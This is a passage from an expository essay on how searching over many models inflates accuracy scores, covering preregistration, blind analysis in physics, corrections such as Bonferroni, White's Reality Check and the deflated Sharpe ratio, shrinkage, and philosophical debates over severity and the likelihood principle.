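Much of model building is exploratory. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes a debate at a psychology conference where some speakers suggested that exploratory work gains little or nothing from preregistration. The leaf researcher can't list in advance every improvement she will think of, but Hofman and colleagues' form doesn't require her to, because it leaves the choice of model open until just before the test. One of their students worried that an earlier project, which had led to important insights, could not have been preregistered, then realized that it had been exploratory and didn't need to be.

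When researchers can foresee a decision, they can register a rule for it. Vaccaro gives the example of planning to use harder questions if accuracy in a pilot study exceeds 90%. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* acknowledges that making decisions before seeing the analysis takes practice.

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) make a more basic criticism in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*. They argue that what we can learn from a statistical test depends on how well its model represents the underlying theory, and that registration does not improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect it to make researchers think more deeply. If the leaf researcher claims that her model works in any orchard but registers a test using only her own, she will get an unbiased measure of how well it works there, but will not learn whether it works in others.

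They are right that registration can't fix such a test. It's less clear whether it encourages more careful thinking. Hofman and colleagues saw students reconsider their choices while filling in the form. In the comparison of 193 pairs of psychology studies, 55% of the preregistered studies included a calculation of the sample size needed, compared with 23% of the others, though careful researchers may be more likely to register. Registration still has the narrower benefit of keeping researchers from inflating an accuracy score by choosing among analyses.

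Even a detailed preregistered plan can't prevent inflated scores on old public data if the researcher has already seen results on those data. Suppose she reads the published scores of 100 models on one test set, then registers a plan to test the winner on the same items. She follows the plan perfectly and gets the same inflated score, because she used those results to choose the model.

Researchers can also absorb such knowledge without noticing, by reading papers about the data set or using it for another purpose. Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to be most useful where researchers can't easily get new data. But researchers in that position are also the most likely to know the old data. They can disclose earlier access to the test data on the form, which alerts readers to the problem but doesn't remove the inflation. To remove it, the researcher in this example would have to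 test the winner on new items.

### How physicists hide their results

A physicist measuring a constant usually knows what earlier experiments found. If her result disagrees, she may search for errors until it moves closer to the accepted value, then stop. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* calls this experimenter's bias, an unintended shift of a measurement toward earlier results or theoretical expectations. This bias can affect even someone who runs only one analysis and corrects only real errors.

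The same paper describes an early solution by the physicist Frank Dunnington, who was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result was proportional to an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an angle of around 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only after he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. An error of one degree would change the result by about 0.3%, so until then he could not tell exactly how his result compared with other values.

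Today a computer can add a secret random number to the result, as Edge's *Blind Analysis* describes. Suppose earlier experiments found 10.0, the new data give 10.4 and the secret number is −3.1. The physicist sees 7.3. If she corrects an error and the figure rises to 7.5, she can't tell whether the true result has moved toward 10.0 or away from it. She removes the secret number only after she has finalized the whole procedure.

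Jefferson Lab's *Blinding thoughts* lists other techniques. Physicists looking for a new particle may hide the part of the data where it should appear and use the rest to predict how many ordinary events that part contains. They may add or remove an unknown number of events, as a Canadian neutrino experiment did. They can also tune their selection rules on a fraction of the data to avoid exaggerating chance fluctuations in the rest.

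In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other fields to use blind analysis more widely (Stanford News, 2015).

### Which forms suit model development

Adding a secret number to every score would not have helped the leaf researcher choose her model. If the number were −6, her four versions would have scored 73.0%, 74.5%, 73.5% and 76.0%. The order is unchanged, so she would have kept the same version, and its test score without the offset, 82.0%, would still have been two points too high. Physicists use the offset to avoid steering toward a particular value, but she was looking for the highest score.

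The offset would help with the different habit of testing versions until one reaches 82%, because someone who doesn't know the true scores can't tell when to stop. Adding a different secret number to each score would also hide how the versions rank, but that is the random noise discussed in the previous section, and on 400 photographs it would have to be large.

Scrambled labels are more useful for preparing data. Before the sessions, Hofman and colleagues gave their students training data with the outcome columns shuffled. The students could look for missing values and see how common each answer was, but could not find out which behaviors went with depression. A researcher can also use scrambled labels to check her code. If she has mistakenly selected genes using all her samples before cross-validation, her classifier will probably score well above chance even on scrambled labels, and she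 can fix the mistake before seeing a real result. She can't use them to choose the best model, because no model truly beats chance on such data.

Blinding also works well for exclusions. The leaf researcher raised one model's score from 80% to 81.6% by removing blurred photographs after looking for them only among its mistakes. Suppose someone who hasn't seen the predictions checks all 400 photographs and finds 16 blurred ones, of which the model got eight right and eight wrong. Removing all 16 leaves 312 correct out of 384, or 81.3%. Most of the increase remains because clear photographs are easier, but the new figure is a fair estimate of accuracy on clear photographs.

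For the final comparison, a colleague can withhold the test labels until the researcher has submitted her models and the code that scores them. The researcher can still study her models' mistakes on the validation data. If she finds a programming error after seeing the test score, she can correct it and report the scores from before and after the correction, but she is no longer blind when she decides which other errors to look for.

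## Correcting for the number of models tried, and whether that number should matter

Preregistration and blind analysis help only researchers who set them up before seeing their results. Many don't, and are left with a finished search and its best score. Statisticians have developed several methods for correcting such a score afterwards. The methods differ mainly in the information they require.

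| Method | What the researcher needs |
| --- | --- |
| Bonferroni correction | The number of tests |
| Reality Check | Every model's result on every test item |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The number of independent trials, the spread of their results and the winner's returns |
| Bootstrap-corrected cross-validation | Every model's predictions for held-out examples |
| Intervals valid after any selection | Every variable that could have entered the regression |
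| Shrinkage | The average true accuracy of comparable models, and how much it varies |

Someone who searched by hand rarely has most of this. People have also long disputed whether the number of models tried should affect what a result means.

### Multiplying the p-value

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by k, the number of tests run. It again relies on the union bound, so it holds even if the tests are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they are.

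Suppose the leaf researcher's first and last versions disagree on 40 photographs, and the last version is right on 26 of them. If the two were equally good, the chance of 26 or more would be 0.040. She compared three later versions with the first, so the corrected p-value is three times that, or 0.12. Even 0.12 is too low, because the correction assumes she fixed the three comparisons in advance. Depending on the scores, she could have reached any of seven later versions, and multiplying by seven gives 0.28.

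*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) applies the correction to a program that provided home visits and child care for premature babies at eight sites. The program had a significant effect at seven sites before the correction and at five after it. A milder method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, leaves six. A stricter correction will miss more real effects.

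### White's Reality Check

The economist Halbert White wanted a method that would work for thousands of similar models. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests whether the best model in a search truly beats a benchmark. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record how much better or worse than the benchmark each model did on each test item.
2. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and use the same sample for every model. For daily prices, draw blocks of consecutive days.
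3. For each model, subtract its average advantage in the real data from its average advantage in the sample. This simulates a world in which no model is better than the benchmark.
4. Keep the largest of these differences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest difference is at least as big as the best model's real advantage.

The scores of models that make the same mistakes rise and fall together in the random samples, so adding a near copy of an existing model hardly changes the p-value.

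White tried to predict the daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index using every combination of three from 29 indicators of the kind traders use, which gave 3,654 models. The best one predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of 758 days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was treated as the only model tried. The Reality Check raised this to 0.20. Bonferroni would have raised it to the maximum of 1, since 3,654 × 0.0036 is about 13.

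Several researchers can share one Reality Check without revealing their models to one another. They need the same data, benchmark and random samples, and each passes on the best result so far and the largest difference so far in each sample. White's example used 500 samples, so each researcher would pass on only 501 numbers. But everyone has to cooperate, including those whose models failed.

The method can miss a good model if the list also contains many bad ones, because step 3 treats every model as equal to the benchmark. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), a 2005 refinement by Peter Hansen is better at detecting real improvements. Neither version covers models that a researcher would have tried if earlier results had been different.

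### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio needs less detail. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct a trading strategy's record both for selection and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It compares the winner with the ratio that the best of k strategies without skill would reach on average:

threshold = s × [ 0.423 × z(1 − 1/k) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718k)) ]

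Here s is the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios, and z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. The bracket is a close approximation to the average largest of k independent normal errors. If SR is the winner's ratio over T periods, the deflated ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below

(SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √( 1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR² )

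Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis how often extreme ones occur. A result of 0.5 means that the winner did exactly as well as the luckiest of k useless strategies would on average. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) reports 0.42 for the best of 901 trading rules, so that rule did slightly worse than this average.

With a short record, the threshold can be very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) calculates it for 545 trials and 139 days of returns, and gets a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 when annualized. With this many trials, the exact number matters little. Increasing it to 1,620, the total after a later round of exploration, would raise the threshold only to about 0.29.

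The number of independent trials is harder to determine, and it can change the conclusion. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) ran 2,304 trials, grouped similar strategies and counted nine independent trials, which gave a deflated ratio of 0.40. Treating all 2,304 as independent, with the same spread, would have given about 0.02. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) acknowledges that independence is difficult to determine and recommends the same kind of grouping.

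Even automated searches can lack the records needed to correct for the number of models tried. In *VST* (2026), a system chose 20 portfolios from 852 candidates but stored only a summary ratio for each. Without the individual returns, the researchers could not calculate the skewness and kurtosis that the correction requires. Many analysts don't attempt a correction. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists neglect of multiple testing among five common errors.

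### Cross-validated scores and regression coefficients

Nested cross-validation removes the inflation from tuning, but it requires training many more models. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018) avoid the extra training by reusing the predictions from ordinary cross-validation. Suppose a researcher has cross-validated 10 models on 100 patients and kept all 1,000 predictions. She draws 100 patients at random, with repeats allowed, which leaves out about 37. She finds the model that does best on the patients she drew and scores it on those left out. The average score over many such draws estimates the accuracy she can expect from choosing the best of these 10 models.

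This works if the 10 models were fixed in advance. If she designed the tenth after seeing how the first nine did on all 100 patients, the patients left out of each draw have already influenced it. The method also can't account for an eleventh model whose predictions she deleted.

*Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) gives a correction that doesn't depend on how many models a researcher tried. She has a fixed set of possible predictors for a linear regression and can choose any of them for any reason, such as a p-value, a plot or a hunch. The correction widens the confidence intervals until they hold simultaneously for every coefficient in every regression she could have chosen. With 10 predictors, there are 1,023 such regressions. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the amount of noise in the data is known, the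 corrected interval extends 2.8 standard errors when the 10 predictors are uncorrelated, and at most 4.3 when they are correlated.

This correction suits manual search better than the others because it works however the researcher chose her model, even if she doesn't remember how. But it covers only the choice of predictors. If she also removed some patients or replaced income with its logarithm, the guarantee no longer applies unless those options were part of the original set. It also applies only to regression coefficients, not to the accuracy of a neural network.

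### Reporting the effort instead

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) surveyed a sample of 50 papers from a leading 2018 conference on language processing. They found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings found, but only 10% reported how many settings the researchers had tried. They also describe manual search as the least reproducible way to choose settings, because different people make different decisions.

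A reader who doesn't know how many tests a researcher ran can calculate how many the result could withstand, then judge whether the researcher is likely to have run more. For example, a p-value of 0.001 stays at or below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for up to 50 tests. Software can also count the trials, as in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), where the system logs every trading strategy it evaluates and uses the total to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. A log like this would not record choices a person makes outside the software, such as removing blurred photographs from a dataset.

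Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers publish a curve showing the best validation score to expect after one trial, two trials and so on. It requires no extra experiments. If someone has tried N random settings, the chance that the best of n new ones scores v or less is estimated as

(share of the N scores that are v or less)ⁿ

and the expected best score follows from these probabilities. On one task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a simple method had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network did better with more. A paper that gave only the final scores would hide this.

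The curve can also suggest how much tuning lay behind a published result. Dodge and colleagues examined a paper that compared a new model with three others. Matching the published scores took about two random trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the new model. With larger budgets, all the models improved substantially and a different one performed best. The original researchers had not said how they chose their settings, and Dodge and colleagues suspected manual tuning.

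In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the estimate is too low on average. Suppose three trials scored 70%, 75% and 80%. For the best of two, the formula gives 77.2%, because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. An unbiased estimator averages over the three possible pairs of different trials instead, which gives 78.3%. In simulations with 50 trials, 95% confidence intervals from a common resampling method contained the true value only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) developed exact confidence bands for these curves.

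The curve makes comparisons fairer, but it does not remove the inflation. A validation score that rises with more trials reflects both better settings and luck. The calculation also assumes that the settings were drawn at random, so it doesn't apply when a person uses earlier results to choose the next settings.

### Shrinking the winner toward its rivals

A Bonferroni correction widens the confidence interval but leaves it centered on the observed score. If a model scores 84% on 1,000 items and is the best of 100, the corrected 95% interval runs from about 79.6% to 88.4%. The true accuracy is unlikely to be near the top of that range, because the highest of many scores is usually an overestimate.

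Shrinkage lowers the estimate itself. Suppose the researcher knows that the true accuracies of comparable models average 80%, with a standard deviation of one point. The score has a standard error of 1.26 points. The best estimate is an average of the score and the rivals' mean, with each weighted by one over its variance:

weight on the score = 1² / (1² + 1.26²) = 0.39

estimate = 80% + 0.39 × (84% − 80%) ≈ 81.5%

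The model scored four points above the others, but a score that high is more likely to come from a good model with good luck than from an extraordinary model. The 95% interval around the new estimate is about 80.0% to 83.1%.

The formula corrects for selection without using the number of models tried. If the researcher draws 100 independent models from this group, the highest score will average 84.0%, and the model that gets it will have an average true accuracy of 81.6%. With 10 models, the figures are 82.5% and 81.0%. Shrinkage gives the right answer in both cases because a longer search produces a higher top score, and the formula lowers higher scores by more.

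Gelman and colleagues base their paper on this idea and recommend a multilevel model, which estimates the group's average and spread from the data at the same time as the individual results. In their view, the problem is usually that researchers analyze each result as if the others did not exist, rather than that they make many comparisons.

One of their examples is a study of test coaching in eight schools. The largest estimated effect was a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the multilevel model reduced this estimate to 11. They then simulated eight schools whose true effects differed only slightly. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of all the significant differences were in the right direction. The multilevel model found a significant difference in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant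 differences were in the right direction.

The multilevel model shrinks the results very little when real differences are large. Gelman and colleagues used it to compare average mathematics scores across US states, and could be confident of more differences than with the official method, which corrected for multiple tests.

The leaf researcher could do a rough version of this calculation. Her four scores average 80.25%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about two points if the errors were independent, so she has no evidence that the versions differ. Moving all four estimates to the average lowers her last version from 82% to 80.25%, close to the true 80%. But four scores are too few to estimate the real spread well, and a full analysis would shrink the 82% somewhat less.

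The answer depends heavily on what she assumes about the rivals. For the model that scored 84%:

| Rivals' average true accuracy | Standard deviation | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.5 points | 80.5% |
| 80% | 1 point | 81.5% |
| 80% | 2 points | 82.9% |
| 82% | 1 point | 82.8% |

An analyst who kept only her best scores would overestimate the average and shrink her scores too little. Shrinkage therefore requires a fair sample of the failures or good information from elsewhere, but not the number of models tried.

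It also needs the models to be exchangeable, meaning that she has no reason beforehand to expect one to be better than another. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated groups of results are hard to model this way. Versions of one project may not be exchangeable, since each builds on the last. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) uses a multilevel model to compare learning algorithms, but says that the question of multiple Bayesian comparisons is still unclear.

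The formula treats a score as true accuracy plus an unrelated chance error. This is a problem when earlier scores helped to shape the model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists independence between the models and the evaluation data among the conditions for a benchmark score to measure true accuracy. Without that independence, shrinking the final score will usually correct too little.

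### The likelihood principle

Someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads. If she planned to toss it exactly 12 times, the p-value for a bias toward heads is 0.073. If she planned to stop at the third tail, which came on the twelfth toss, it is 0.033. The same tosses are therefore significant at the 5% level under the second plan but not under the first.

Many statisticians find this absurd. According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood contains all the evidence that the data provide about a hypothesis. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. If h is the coin's chance of landing heads, the likelihood is proportional to h⁹(1 − h)³ under both plans, so the evidence is the same regardless of what the person would have done if the data had been different.

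The same argument applies to models. Suppose two laboratories test the same program on the same 1,000 items, and it gets 830 right. The first laboratory tested nothing else, while the second also tried 99 other programs. If neither used the test items to build this program, the likelihood of a true accuracy p is proportional to p^830 × (1 − p)^170 for both. A correction based on the number of trials would give the laboratories different answers about the same program and results, even though the program's accuracy does not depend on whether the second laboratory kept a record of its other trials. It is also unclear whose trials to count. Few people would include models that a stranger tested on the same data, although White's method, taken strictly, requires them.

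Under the likelihood principle, a researcher still can't leave out the other 99 scores, because they are also data and help show how accurate such programs usually are. If both laboratories know that the average accuracy is 80% and the standard deviation is one point, shrinkage gives both an estimate of 81.2%. If only the second laboratory knows this, the estimates may differ because of its extra information, but not because the laboratories had different intentions.

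### Mayo's requirement of a severe test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects this view in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025). She argues that a claim lacks support if little or nothing has been done to find its flaws. Besides agreeing with the data, the claim must have passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false.

The two laboratories ran very different tests of the claim that the 83% program is more than 80% accurate. If the first laboratory's only program had a true accuracy of 80%, it would have had a 0.9% chance of scoring 83% or more. If all 100 of the second laboratory's programs had a true accuracy of 80% and made their mistakes independently, there would have been a 59% chance that at least one scored that high. The second laboratory's procedure was therefore poor at detecting whether the claim was false, so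 on Mayo's account the same 830 correct answers give its claim much less support.

Mayo also objects that Bayesian methods do not reliably prevent this mistake. She quotes Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who accepted in 1963 that a researcher who keeps collecting data until a result is significant will eventually reject a true hypothesis. They still held that the data mean the same as if she had fixed the sample size beforehand. Shrinkage would reduce the second laboratory's 83% to 81.2% only because of the assumption about the rivals. A researcher who assumes that all accuracies are equally likely will get an estimate of almost exactly 83%, however many programs she tried.

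Severity depends on more than the number of trials. A search is harmful when it makes a false conclusion easier to reach. Mayo gives the example of police who search a DNA database for a match to a sample from a crime. They may compare the sample with thousands of people, but a reliable matching procedure will rarely pick out the wrong person, and ruling out the others strengthens the case against the one who matches.

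At the conference where Mayo presented these ideas, the philosopher Ben Jantzen said that machine learning leaderboards are not severe tests. Mayo answered that competitions have safeguards such as hidden data and limits on submissions. She was not yet convinced that climbing a leaderboard is comparable to searching for significant p-values.

It can be hard to tell how severe a test was after a search by hand. In a comment on Mayo's post, the statistician Christian Hennig notes that researchers choose the data, the metric and how much to tune each algorithm. He thinks this selection is far too complex to correct for as if someone had run 10 tests. He recommends separate comparisons by people with no interest in which method wins.

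### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long asked whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from fitting one already known (accommodation). It is puzzling that the order should matter, since the theory and the data are the same either way. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give an answer based on overfitting.

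"Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" compares a scientist who builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest with one who builds a theory from all of it. The second scientist may overfit. The first can't fit noise in data she hasn't seen, so if her prediction succeeds, that is evidence that she did not overfit the data she had. The order of events matters because an outsider can learn something from it about how the theory was built.

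This gives prediction a limited advantage. If the outsider can see that the second scientist guarded against overfitting, for example by using a suitable penalty for each extra parameter, accommodation need not be worse than prediction, and it may even be better because she used more data. In Cook's example with 100 noisy measurements from a cubic polynomial, a cubic fitted to all 100 points is usually closer to the truth than one fitted to 50. The outsider can see that a cubic is too simple to closely fit the noise in 100 points, so a successful prediction adds little reassurance.

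A neural network with millions of parameters is much harder to judge by inspection, and its designer may not remember every choice that led to it. A successful prediction on unseen data is then valuable because nobody has to reconstruct those choices. A detailed record of the choices can partly make up for a missing test set because both provide evidence about whether the researcher overfitted.

### Where the three views agree

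Suppose a program stores all the test answers and scores 100%. Mayo would say that it could not have failed the test. Hitchcock and Sober would call the score accommodation with no protection against overfitting. Someone who follows the likelihood principle can also reject the score as evidence of accuracy, because the program would score 100% whatever its true accuracy, so the likelihood is the same for every possible accuracy. How someone built a model matters to all of them when it changes the probability of the score.

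They would also all welcome new data. Suppose the second laboratory tests its 83% program on 1,000 fresh items and gets 815 right. Mayo could treat this as a new test of one program chosen in advance, and estimate its accuracy at 81.5%. Someone using shrinkage would combine both tests with the information about the rivals and get about 81.3%. The difference between these estimates is much smaller than the standard error of either test.

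The disagreement has practical consequences when no new data are available. A medical researcher with 100 patients and an incomplete record of her choices can report a shrunken estimate if she is willing to defend an assumption about how accurate such models usually are. Mayo would still want to know how easily the researcher's procedure could have produced the result by luck, which nobody can determine without a complete record.
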